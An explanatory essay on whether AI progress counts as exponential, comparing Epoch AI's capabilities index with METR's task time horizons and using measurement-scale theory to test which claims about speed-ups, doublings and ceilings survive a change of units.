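# Testing whether AI progress is exponential when capability has no agreed unit

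## What it means to say that AI progress is exponential

Many researchers, companies and commentators describe AI progress as exponential, which strictly means growth by the same factor in every equal period of time. Others think progress is steady or levelling off. Two graphs often cited in this argument have different shapes, although they cover largely the same AI models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of the best models has risen in a nearly straight line since late 2024. Their time horizon, plotted in minutes, stays almost flat for years and then rises steeply.

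Epoch AI, a research organisation, infers a model's ECI, a single number, from its scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems). The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model takes.

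The table below compares the two measures for six models. The release dates and ECI values come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The first five horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last comes from *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which METR published after correcting a statistical mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so some of the older figures are a little too high relative to the newest one.

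| Model | Release | ECI | 50% time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 320 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 719 |

The last step, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, took about ten weeks. It added 399 minutes, more than the 320 gained in the whole previous history of AI. In ECI points, though, it was only about a sixth of the gain since GPT-4. To decide which graph shows how AI progresses, we need terms for the shapes of growth and then for the scales on which people draw them.

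### Linear, exponential and S-shaped growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every unit of time. The formula is y = a + bt, where a is the starting value, b is the gain per unit of time and t is the time.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. One way to write this is y = a × 2^(t/T), where a is the starting value and T is the doubling time. The speed of growth is proportional to the current level, so the absolute gains keep growing.

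An S-curve, or logistic curve, has a ceiling K and follows the formula y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))). Its speed of growth is proportional to the level already reached multiplied by the share of the ceiling still left to climb. Early on, almost all of the ceiling is left, so the curve is close to an exponential with growth rate r. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, when it reaches half the ceiling at time t₀, and then it flattens.

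A mathematics report in the review Inference compares the linear series 1 + 10n with the exponential series 2^n. The next table adds an S-curve that also starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 100.

| Step n | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 1 + 10n | 1 | 21 | 41 | 61 | 81 | 101 |
| Exponential: 2^n | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| S-curve: 100 / (1 + 99 × 2^(−n)) | 1 | 3.9 | 13.9 | 39.3 | 72.1 | 91.2 |

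The exponential series trails the linear one until step 6, then pulls away from it. Exponential growth can therefore be slow, although people often use "exponential" to mean "fast". A savings account at 2% interest grows exponentially but takes about 36 years to double. The S-curve is almost indistinguishable from the exponential at step 2 and only 13% below it at step 4. It passes its inflection point between steps 6 and 7, and by step 10 it is closer to the straight line than to the exponential.

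### Doubling time and the logarithmic axis

The doubling time is the T in the exponential formula. It can be estimated from a percentage growth rate with the rule of 72, which Kucharski explains in *Exponentially counterintuitive*. Something that grows by x% a week takes roughly 72/x weeks to double. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about 1,000.

The doubling time between two readings of a quantity is the elapsed time divided by the number of doublings. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes and Opus 4.5's was 320 minutes, a factor of 91, or about 6.5 doublings. The two models were released 986 days apart, which gives a doubling time of roughly 150 days. This estimate depends entirely on two models. METR fits a line through the leading models released since 2023 and gets 131 days. Its figure is 196 days for the whole series since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024. A strict exponential has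 one doubling time, so the spread needs an explanation, which could lie in the models, the choice of tasks or the small number of data points.

The standard way to see a doubling time on a graph is to draw the vertical axis on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal factors, so the stretch from 1 to 2 is as tall as the stretch from 100 to 200. Taking base-2 logarithms of both sides of the exponential formula gives

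log₂ y = log₂ a + t/T

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. Halve the doubling time and the line becomes twice as steep. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) applies this to METR's graph, whose straight line on a logarithmic axis corresponds to a fixed doubling time. Linear growth looks quite different on such an axis: it rises steeply and then bends over. An S-curve starts out straight there and bends towards the horizontal.

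The two opening graphs show roughly the same trend once METR's horizons are plotted on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the logarithm of the horizon when comparing it with the ECI, because this puts the numbers on an approximately linear scale. Across the six models in the first table, the ECI rose by a similar amount for each doubling of the horizon. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, it rose by 28.8 points while the horizon doubled 7.7 times, or about 3.7 points per doubling. The same calculation from GPT-4 to each of the other four models gives between 3.7 and 4.1, though Epoch AI put the figure at roughly 5 when it launched the index.

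The match is looser between individual models. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 have nearly the same ECI, but their horizons are 214 and 320 minutes. That gap may be noise, since METR's uncertainty ranges for the two models (117 to 480 minutes and 170 to 729 minutes) each contain the other model's central estimate. The ECI also hasn't risen in one straight line over the whole period. Epoch AI fits a slope of 6 points a year to the older kind of language model and 14 points a year to "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering and first appeared in September 2024.

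### What the numbers on a scale permit

Transforming an axis can turn a curve into a straight line, so it matters which transformations are legitimate. That depends on the type of scale. Each type permits only transformations that relabel the numbers while preserving everything the scale measures.

Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale, which records only order. Any relabelling that preserves the order works equally well, so the first three finishers could be numbered 1, 5 and 90 instead of 1, 2 and 3. The places alone don't show whether the winner led by a second or a minute.

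Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal amounts, so the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as the rise from 20 to 30. Zero is a convention (the freezing point of water). Multiplying an interval scale by a positive constant and adding any constant gives an equally valid scale, as in the conversion to Fahrenheit, F = 1.8 × C + 32. The two rises are still equal after conversion, at 18 degrees each. But 10 and 20 degrees Celsius become 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the second number is no longer twice the first.

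Metres form a ratio scale, which is an interval scale with a true zero. The only way to convert measurements on a ratio scale to another unit is to multiply them by a positive constant. A plank that is twice as long as another in metres is therefore also twice as long in feet, so "twice as much" has a meaning.

The ECI has no true zero, so a percentage change in it doesn't measure how much models have improved. Epoch set the scale by pinning two reference models to 130 and 150, which puts GPT-4 at 126.2 and Opus 4.6 at 155.0, a rise of 23% in three years. If Epoch had pinned the reference models to 30 and 50 instead, the scores would be 26.2 and 55.0, and AI would appear to have more than doubled. Epoch makes the weaker claim that the scale is linear, meaning that a jump of 10 points should, in theory, be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. That would make the ECI an interval scale, but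 the claim depends on assumptions in the statistical model behind the index.

Minutes are a better unit, since a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. But this does not necessarily mean that completing the longer task takes twice the ability. The price of wine is also on a ratio scale, and few people would conclude that a 40-euro bottle is exactly twice as good as a 20-euro one.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) treats the problem more formally. It draws on a tradition that defines measurement as mapping things onto numbers so that a relation among the things matches a relation among the numbers. For AI, the things are systems, the relation is "is at least as capable as", and the matching relation among numbers is "greater than or equal to". If such comparisons are all anyone can observe, the mapping fixes only the order of the systems.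 An interval scale would also require evidence about the size of the gaps between them, and a ratio scale would require a true zero of capability as well.

### Who calls it exponential, and what they are talking about

METR reported in January 2026 that it had found "a steady exponential increase" in the time horizon. Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser had made a broader case for exponential progress in his essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, dated 27 September 2025. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he used several sets of evaluations to argue against claims of stagnation. He compared those claims with early reactions to COVID-19, when the scale of the pandemic was "obvious from extrapolating the exponential trends".

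Critics dispute different parts of the claim that AI progress is exponential. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), accepts that some measures have doubled repeatedly but denies that they will keep doing so: "Babies don't keep doubling forever, and nor will AI progress." The analogy to a baby that doubles its weight in four months is a fair warning against careless extrapolation, and Marcus names possible causes of a slowdown, such as shortages of energy and chips. But the analogy doesn't indicate when the slowdown would come, which a forecaster would need to know.

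The Substack essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, apparently from March 2026, denies that AI progress has been exponential. It disputes the exponential curves that Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, fitted to four sets of benchmark results, all of them percentages. On GDPval, which compares models with human experts, the fitted curve doubled every 237 days and had reached 87% in early March, so it would pass 100%, the highest possible score, around 21 April. The essay concludes that the improvement is logistic and that AI progress will slow down and plateau.

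This argument is right that an exponential cannot describe a percentage for long, but its second half does not follow. Any score with a maximum of 100% has to flatten as it approaches that maximum, whether the models are slowing down, improving steadily or speeding up. The essay attributes this flattening to AI, when it results from the test's upper limit.

People call three different things in AI exponential: the inputs, the measured scores, and capability itself. Inputs such as computing power, data and money have natural units, so their growth can be exponential in the strict sense. But exponential growth in inputs does not imply exponential growth in results. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power adds 5 points to some score. If computing power grows tenfold each year, the score rises in a straight line, by 5 points a year. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes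 exponentially larger inputs as leading to "large advances in performance", without saying whether those advances are exponential.

It is not always clear whether a measure tracks inputs or capability. The Substack essay suggests that exponential growth in METR's measure might reflect models running for longer on each problem, which would make it partly a measure of inputs. METR stresses that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not the time a model spends on it, and that AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do. This corrects a common misreading of the graph but doesn't fully answer the objection, because extra running time could still help models complete the harder tasks.

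A score is the result evaluators record when they test a model, such as a percentage, an ECI value or a time horizon in minutes. Capability is how well an AI system can do tasks, in general or in a particular field, and scores serve as a proxy for it. Both opening graphs plot scores, and both can be accurate records of them. Drawing a conclusion about capability from either graph requires an assumption about how scores relate to capability. The simplest assumption is that equal increases in score represent equal increases in capability. Under that assumption, capability grows roughly exponentially when the score is in minutes, but roughly linearly, at least since September 2024, when the score is in ECI points for largely the same models.

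## Stating the claim and checking whether it survives a change of scale

The claim "AI is improving faster than it used to" is too vague to test. It doesn't specify which quantity has improved or in what unit, which models count, which years to compare, or what the data would look like if the claim were false. A tester has to specify these before looking at a graph, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the unit and starting date that give the more appealing curve.

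Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* comes close to a testable version of the claim. It measures progress as the rise, in ECI points per year, in the best score any model has reached so far. Epoch compares the last two years of its data with the two years before them and reports that progress accelerated by 90% in April 2024. The obvious alternative is a single straight line through all four years.

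A good exponential fit means little until it is compared with other curves, because several may fit the same points. METR compares its exponential trend with a straight line, an S-curve and a hyperbola (a curve that would reach infinity at a finite date). METR also warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A claim about "frontier models" based on METR's data therefore covers only the ones METR measured.

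Once the claim is written down, the next step is to ask whether it would still hold if the same facts were expressed in different numbers. This check goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed classifying scales by how their numbers can be changed without spoiling their use. If a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes every value, he wrote, it is not even an interval scale. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, gives the resulting rule in its usual modern form: measurements support a claim only if the claim stays true under every permitted transformation. All the permitted versions represent the facts equally well, so anything that differs between them cannot be one of those facts.

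### Any rising series can take any rising shape

Suppose evaluators can only rank models, so that any relabelling that keeps the order is permitted. A rising series then has no shape of its own, and the proof takes a few lines. Let the best scores at dates t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ be x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. Choose any curve g that rises all the way, such as an exponential, a straight line or an S-curve. Now give each score a new label:

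f(xᵢ) = g(tᵢ)

and join the labels with straight lines to cover the scores in between. A higher score belongs to a later date, and g is higher at a later date, so a higher score always gets a higher label. The relabelling f therefore keeps the order, and the relabelled series lies exactly on g.

Three models from METR's January 2026 table serve as a running example. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August, 113 days later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, 109 days after that.

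| | o3 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days since o3 | 0 | 113 | 222 |
| 50% time horizon in minutes | 121 | 214 | 320 |
| Relabelled as a straight line | 0 | 113 | 222 |
| Relabelled as an exponential (doubles every 111 days) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Relabelled as an S-curve (ceiling of 100) | 9.4 | 50.0 | 89.8 |

Every row ranks the models in the same order. In the last row, the inflection point falls on the day GPT-5 came out, but this has no significance because a different g would have put it on another day.

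No one would publish labels like these, but the designer of a benchmark can produce the same effect by accident. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how. As *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out, a designer may have packed the test with tasks of about the same difficulty, so that a 10-point gain early on reflects quite different progress from a 10-point gain later. Imagine a test of 100 tasks at five levels of difficulty, and suppose that the best model masters exactly one more level each year. Three designers distribute the tasks differently:

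| Tasks at levels 1 to 5 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25, 0 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Straight line |
| 10, 10, 20, 40, 20 | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% | Doubles every year |
| 10, 40, 40, 10, 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% | Roughly an S-curve |

The models are the same throughout. Their gain of one level a year doesn't show that the straight line is the correct one, because the levels also give only an order. The step from level 3 to level 4 may not be as large as the step from level 1 to level 2.

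The LessWrong post recommends the most suspicion when nobody can say what a benchmark measures, when its tasks are very mixed, or when there is no principled reason for the choice of tasks and grading. It recommends less suspicion of measures that directly estimate a real-world quantity. A time horizon in minutes seems to be one, though whether minutes of human work can stand in for capability is a separate question.

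### Which claims survive

A stronger scale permits fewer transformations, so more claims keep the same truth value under all of them. In the table below, "yes" means that the claim's truth does not depend on which permitted set of numbers the evaluators use.

| Claim | Ordinal scale | Interval scale | Ratio scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A is better than B" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Progress stopped" (no new best after a given date) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
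| "Threshold passed by date D" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Progress sped up" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The inflection is past" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The gain per year doubles every n months" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Doubles every n months" | No | No | Yes |

Perrier warns that one AI system can beat another on some tasks and lose to it on others. There may then be no single ranking of the two, only separate rankings by task. If so, a claim about "capability" in general fails even before the question of units comes up.

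A threshold survives relabelling as long as it is defined by a particular system or task, such as "the level of GPT-5" or "completes this particular task", and not by a number. The threshold then gets a new label along with everything else. This is why forecasts of when AI will reach such a threshold are among the few predictions about AI that need no unit.

The claim "progress sped up" compares two speeds. On an interval scale, multiplying all the scores by a constant multiplies both speeds by that constant, and adding a constant changes neither, so the ratio between the speeds stays the same. Epoch's figure of 90% therefore has a definite meaning if the ECI has equal intervals. If the ECI only ranks models, the relabelling proof applies, and the same data could show an acceleration of any size or a slowdown.

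Claims of doubling survive fewer changes of scale, because an interval scale has no true zero. Adding 100 to the series 1, 2, 4, 8 gives 101, 102, 104, 108, in which only the gains still double. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that saying AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" requires an interval scale, and that claims of exponential progress or "10x better" also require a true zero. A true zero is needed for "ten times better" and "capability doubles every seven months", but requiring one for exponential growth is a little too strict. If the gains grow by a constant factor, the series is exponential apart from an unknown starting level, and an interval scale is enough to detect that.

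The table has no row for "AI progress has a ceiling" because the phrase covers two different claims. One is that the scores approach some finite number and never exceed it. Whether this is true depends entirely on the scale. The series 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on grows without limit, but relabelling every value x as x/(x + 1) gives 0.50, 0.67, 0.80, 0.89 and so on, which keeps the same order and approaches a ceiling of 1. Relabelling can also remove a ceiling. A success rate can't exceed 100%, but the odds of success have no upper limit. A rate of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, 90% to 9 and 99% to 99.

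The other claim is that at some point no new model is better than the best existing one. If so, the line stays flat on every scale, because models that tie on one scale tie on all of them. "Progress has stopped" is therefore much safer to assert than "progress is levelling off", although people often treat the second as a milder version of the first. It can still be wrong, since models that differ in capability can tie at 100% on a test, and progress may resume after a six-month halt.

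### One speed-up that is also a slowdown

Minutes are on a ratio scale, so both differences and ratios between horizons are meaningful. For the three models above, the two calculations lead to opposite conclusions.

The horizon rose by 93 minutes in the 113 days between o3 and GPT-5, and by 106 minutes in the 109 days between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. Measured in minutes, progress sped up by 18%, from 0.82 to 0.97 minutes a day. But the same increases amount to 0.82 and 0.58 doublings. On that scale progress slowed by 27%, from 0.73 to 0.53 doublings per 100 days.

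Both statements are true of the time horizon, and they don't conflict as long as each keeps its unit. They conflict when someone drops the unit and says that AI progress sped up in late 2025, because that claim depends on how capability relates to minutes. A simple way to test how much the conclusion depends on this relationship is to raise every horizon to a power p, recompute the two speeds, and find the power at which the conclusion flips. A power of 1 leaves the horizons in minutes. Lower powers compress the long horizons relative to the short ones, and as p approaches zero the scale behaves like a logarithm, which measures progress in doublings (more exactly, (xᵖ − 1)/p tends to the natural logarithm of x).

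| Scale | o3 to GPT-5, gain per 100 days | GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, gain per 100 days | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes squared (p = 2) | 27,571 | 51,930 | +88% |
| Minutes (p = 1) | 82.3 | 97.2 | +18% |
| p = 0.65 | 8.97 | 8.97 | 0% |
| Square root of minutes (p = 0.5) | 3.21 | 2.99 | −7% |
| Doublings (logarithm) | 0.73 | 0.53 | −27% |

The verdict changes from a slowdown to a speed-up at a power of about 0.65, where a model with twice the horizon counts as 57% more capable. Someone who thinks a doubled horizon is worth more than that should conclude that progress sped up, and someone who thinks it is worth less should conclude that it slowed down. Few people have an opinion that precise, so this speed-up is not a finding about capability. If the verdict changed only at a power of 0.05, minutes and their square root would give the same verdict, and the claim would deserve more trust.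 Passing the check would still not prove the claim, since powers are only one family of relabellings and a scale could bend in some other way in the middle.

Measurement noise weakens the example further. METR calls its uncertainty ranges "still very wide", and the one for o3 runs from 74 to 201 minutes. With the figures for o3 and Opus 4.5 held fixed, progress sped up in both minutes and doublings if GPT-5's true horizon was below about 198 minutes, and slowed down in both if it was above about 222. The two scales give different answers only between those values. GPT-5's range, 117 to 480 minutes, is about fifteen times as wide as that gap, so measurement error could easily matter more than the choice of scale.

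METR's older task suite is a real example of this. On that suite, the same three models had horizons of 94, 138 and 289 minutes. Progress speeds up from 0.39 to 1.39 minutes a day and from 0.49 to 0.98 doublings per 100 days, so the slowdown in doublings disappears. The January figures also predate METR's downward correction of March 2026. Cutting the figure for Opus 4.5 alone by little more than 5% would turn the speed-up in minutes into a slowdown.

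The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that METR's data show a trend over several years but not over shorter periods, because the evaluation fails to separate models whose abilities obviously differ. The result here is consistent with that. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), a main author of the original study similarly complains that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. However, METR says it computes each model's interval separately, by resampling the tasks. All three models faced largely the same tasks, so they share part of the error, and comparisons between them may be more precise than the three intervals suggest. The proper check would be to draw one sample of tasks for all three models, compute both speeds, and repeat this many times.

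### Scales between ordinal and interval

So far the choice has been between knowing only the order of the models and knowing that all the gaps between them are equal. Larroulet Philippi objects that researchers are rarely in either position. His example is Mohs's scale of mineral hardness, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which and is the standard textbook example of an ordinal scale. Mohs believed that the steps were fairly similar in size, except for the last one, from 9 to 10, and later measurements largely proved him right. Treating his scale as purely ordinal would discard what he knew about the gaps.

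Knowing only the order of the gaps can settle some claims about AI. If evaluators could establish that Opus 4.5 improved on GPT-5 by at least as much as GPT-5 had improved on o3, then progress sped up, because the later improvement took four days less. They would not need to know how large either improvement was. Psychologists have long asked people for such judgements. The sone scale of loudness, which Stevens helped to develop, is based on listeners' comparisons of pairs of tones. It is doubtful that human judges could compare improvements between AI models as reliably, since they would first have to agree on which tasks to look at.

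A limit on how much the scale can be stretched or compressed can also protect a claim. In the example, progress measured in minutes sped up by 18%. Progress in capability also sped up as long as an extra minute between 214 and 320 is worth, on average, at least 85% as much capability as an extra minute between 121 and 214. On the logarithmic scale it is worth only 62% as much, so progress slowed down. Larroulet Philippi imagines a researcher who knows that no interval on a scale is three or more times as large as another. That bound is too loose to help here, but it would protect any claim that one speed was more than three times another.

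Knowing only whether a change of scale compresses or stretches the upper end can also be enough to tell whether a claim survives it. Larroulet Philippi describes a scale that permits only concave relabellings, which keep the order and may compress the upper end but never stretch it. A slowdown survives every such relabelling, because if the gains per day were already shrinking, compressing the later ones can only shrink them further relative to the earlier ones. By the same reasoning, a speed-up survives every relabelling that only stretches the upper end. Minutes are a stretched version of doublings, so a speed-up in doublings is also a speed-up in minutes and on every power scale between the two.

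Readers who are unsure whether to count minutes or doublings, but think the right scale lies somewhere between them, can accept a speed-up if it appears in doublings and a slowdown if it appears in minutes. METR's older figures for the three models show a speed-up in doublings, so these readers can accept it. The January figures show neither a speed-up in doublings nor a slowdown in minutes, so these readers can't conclude either from them.

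Larroulet Philippi is right that even when a scale isn't an interval scale, some ways of rescaling it can be less justified than others. But his argument isn't evidence about AI, so anyone who claims that AI progress has sped up still has to say what is known about the sizes of the gaps between capability levels, and how it is known.

### The dispute over permissible statistics

Stevens also concluded from his classification that the type of scale determines which statistics are appropriate, and statisticians have argued about this ever since. In his view, researchers can take the median of ordinal data, but they need an interval scale to take a mean and a ratio scale to take logarithms. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) traces this to the idea that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a good statistic should not depend on which one someone chose.

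Means are restricted because a change of scale can alter how two averages compare. Larroulet Philippi gives the example of two groups of minerals, one with hardness 2, 3 and 4 and the other with 3, 3 and 3. Both average 3. Replacing every value x with 2ˣ keeps the order but changes the averages to 9.3 and 8, so the first group now looks harder. Comparisons of averages over AI models or benchmarks can change in the same way. He also describes an exception. If this year's best model beats last year's best, this year's second beats last year's second, and so on down two lists of equal length, then this year's average is higher on every scale that keeps the order.

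The restriction on logarithms matters more for growth curves. The numbers 10, 20 and 40 are equally spaced on a logarithmic axis, but if the zero point is moved so that they become 110, 120 and 140, the spacing is no longer equal. A straight line on a logarithmic axis is therefore informative for minutes, which have a true zero. For ECI points, whether the line is straight would depend on where Epoch happened to put the zero.

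In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to Stevens's scale types, which designers of statistical software had begun to use to guide the choice of analysis. They complain that this use leaves the classical criticisms of Stevens unanswered and ignores decades of work in data analysis. A common form of the objection is that statistics do not depend on scale type. A computer can average any column of numbers or fit a line through it, and the result is correct for those numbers, whatever they stand for. Stevens had partly conceded this. Psychologists routinely took means of ordinal scores, often with fruitful results, and he thought that outlawing the practice "would probably serve no good purpose". He insisted only that such means are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

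The best reply comes from the psychologist Joel Michell, whose argument Larroulet Philippi endorses. Michell argues that the rule allows any calculation but limits what we can conclude from the result about the thing being measured. This seems right, and it grants the critics most of what they want. A forecaster who only wants to predict next year's best ECI score can fit a straight line without considering scale types, because the prediction will be checked in ECI points. The forecaster needs equal intervals only to conclude from the straight line that capability itself is growing at a steady pace.

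## Judging whether human task time can carry a doubling time

The time horizon is expressed in minutes, which have a true zero, so it looks like a measure that can double. The minutes are the time people take to do tasks, not the time the AI takes, and METR assigns them to a model through a series of measurements and a statistical fit. How those steps work determines what a doubling of the horizon implies about capability.

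### How METR gets from stopwatches to a trend line

METR presented the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues), which assembled 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest is picking the shell script out of four file names. A nine-minute task is fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is making a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster.

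The first step is to time people doing the tasks. METR used more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of its successful completion times, so a task completed once in 30 minutes and once in 120 has a length of 60 minutes (the ordinary average would be 75). Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

Next, each AI model attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. It then fits a curve to the results:

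p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, which is why h is called the 50% horizon. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.7 would have these chances:

| Task length (minutes) | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
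|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but had nearly the same doubling time.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The horizons ranged from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, and the line gave a doubling time of 207 days, with an uncertainty range of 166 to 240 days.

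This procedure doesn't force the horizon to grow exponentially. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the growth is an empirical result, which they don't challenge. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord takes the clear trend across very different tasks as a sign that METR is measuring something real. Even if every horizon were really half as long as reported, the doubling time would stay the same, and Kwa and colleagues calculate that AI would reach month-long tasks only 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, AI would reach them 4.8 years later.

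The claim that the horizon doubles about every seven months is therefore well defined and supported by evidence. It is harder to say whether capability doubles along with the horizon.

### The steady score behind the exponential

The essay in which Lewis asks for an interval scale also compares the horizons with the share of METR's tasks that each model completes. This raw score rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the horizon, by about 6 percentage points per doubling. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* notes that o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 had raw scores of 66%, 70% and 75%, while the horizon roughly tripled. The commenter suggests that if METR had published only the scores, sceptics could have pointed to a year of heavy investment that raised them by about 10 points.

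The range of task lengths explains the 6 points. METR's tasks run from one second to 30 hours, which is about 16.7 doublings. If they were spread evenly over those doublings, and each model completed every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, each doubling of the horizon would add 100/16.7, or 6.0 points. Real tasks bunch together in places and real models fail some short tasks, but the result is still close to 6.

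*How to game the METR plot* concludes that the exponential trend follows "almost tautologically" from the logistic curve. Its author could recover the trend from overall accuracy, with β fixed at 0.7, without knowing which tasks each model had solved. Replies in the comments make a good case that the curve doesn't produce the trend. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, swapped the logistic curve for a cruder one and still got exponential growth, though with huge error bars. Another commenter assumed no overall curve and estimated success at each length only from tasks of similar length, which increased the uncertainty somewhat but left the trend much the same. The METR employee says the trend is exponential because the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length and the models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate.

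Since METR chose the spread of tasks, it is tempting to conclude that METR also chose the exponential. But a different spread would change the scores much more than the horizons. Suppose a second suite had its tasks spread evenly over the minutes, so that there were as many between 20 and 21 hours as in the first hour. With the same simplification as before, the scores would be:

| Model's horizon | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
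|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, tasks spread evenly over doublings | 71% | 77% | 83% | 89% | 95% |
| Score, tasks spread evenly over minutes | 3% | 7% | 13% | 27% | 53% |

In principle, a model's horizon is the same in both suites, even though scores rise at a steady rate in one and exponentially in the other. The nearly straight line of raw scores is therefore no evidence that capability itself grows linearly. The horizon is more robust than the score, although in practice it also depends on which tasks are in the suite.

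Thomas Kwa, lead author of the METR study, defends the method on similar grounds in a comment under *How to game the METR plot*. He writes that METR deliberately built a suite with a wide range of task lengths, and that the empirical work was mostly to show that success follows a logistic curve in human time. The result could have been different, since he notes that on some other benchmarks the length of a task was a poor guide to how difficult it was for models.

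Nguyen and Fithian checked how difficulty for AI rises with human task time, using 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI models. The standard fit assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead let the data determine the shape of the curve, and found that difficulty rose by a nearly constant amount per doubling over most of the range but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

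This weakens the idea that every doubling is an equal step, at least for the models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons fell in the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability on a scale unconnected to minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched the logarithm of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons matched METR's less closely. METR's graph may therefore track ability, in this statistical sense, better than it tracks minutes. If the logarithm of the horizon measures ability, an exponential trend in minutes is a straight line in ability.

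### Whose minutes they are

Lewis suggests that time and ability might be related in this way because people may need exponentially more time as a task gets harder for them. An adult recalls a multiplication table in seconds, while a child has to work it out. The same adult might need weeks with a textbook to answer one exam question for mathematics doctoral students, but few would say that a doctoral student is thousands of times better at mathematics. Research on human test-takers also suggests this, since their completion times tend to vary by factors rather than by fixed amounts. If so, a steady rise in the difficulty that models can handle would appear as exponential growth in their horizons.

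Kwa, who defends the measure, arrives at nearly the same relationship. He treats a task at one level of complexity as several tasks from the level below: getting groceries means driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. If each task combines three from the level below and the simplest tasks take a minute, tasks at successive levels take 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243 minutes. If a model masters one more level each year, its horizon triples each year. Better measurements of AI cannot settle the remaining question of whether "capability" should mean the level or the minutes.

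How long a task takes depends on who does it, which is a separate problem that better measurements of people would help with. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some software problems that METR's staff had already solved in their own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One problem took a staff member 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The AI models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times and lower than the staff's times predicted, so the horizon seems closer to the time a competent newcomer needs than to the time needed by someone who knows the code.

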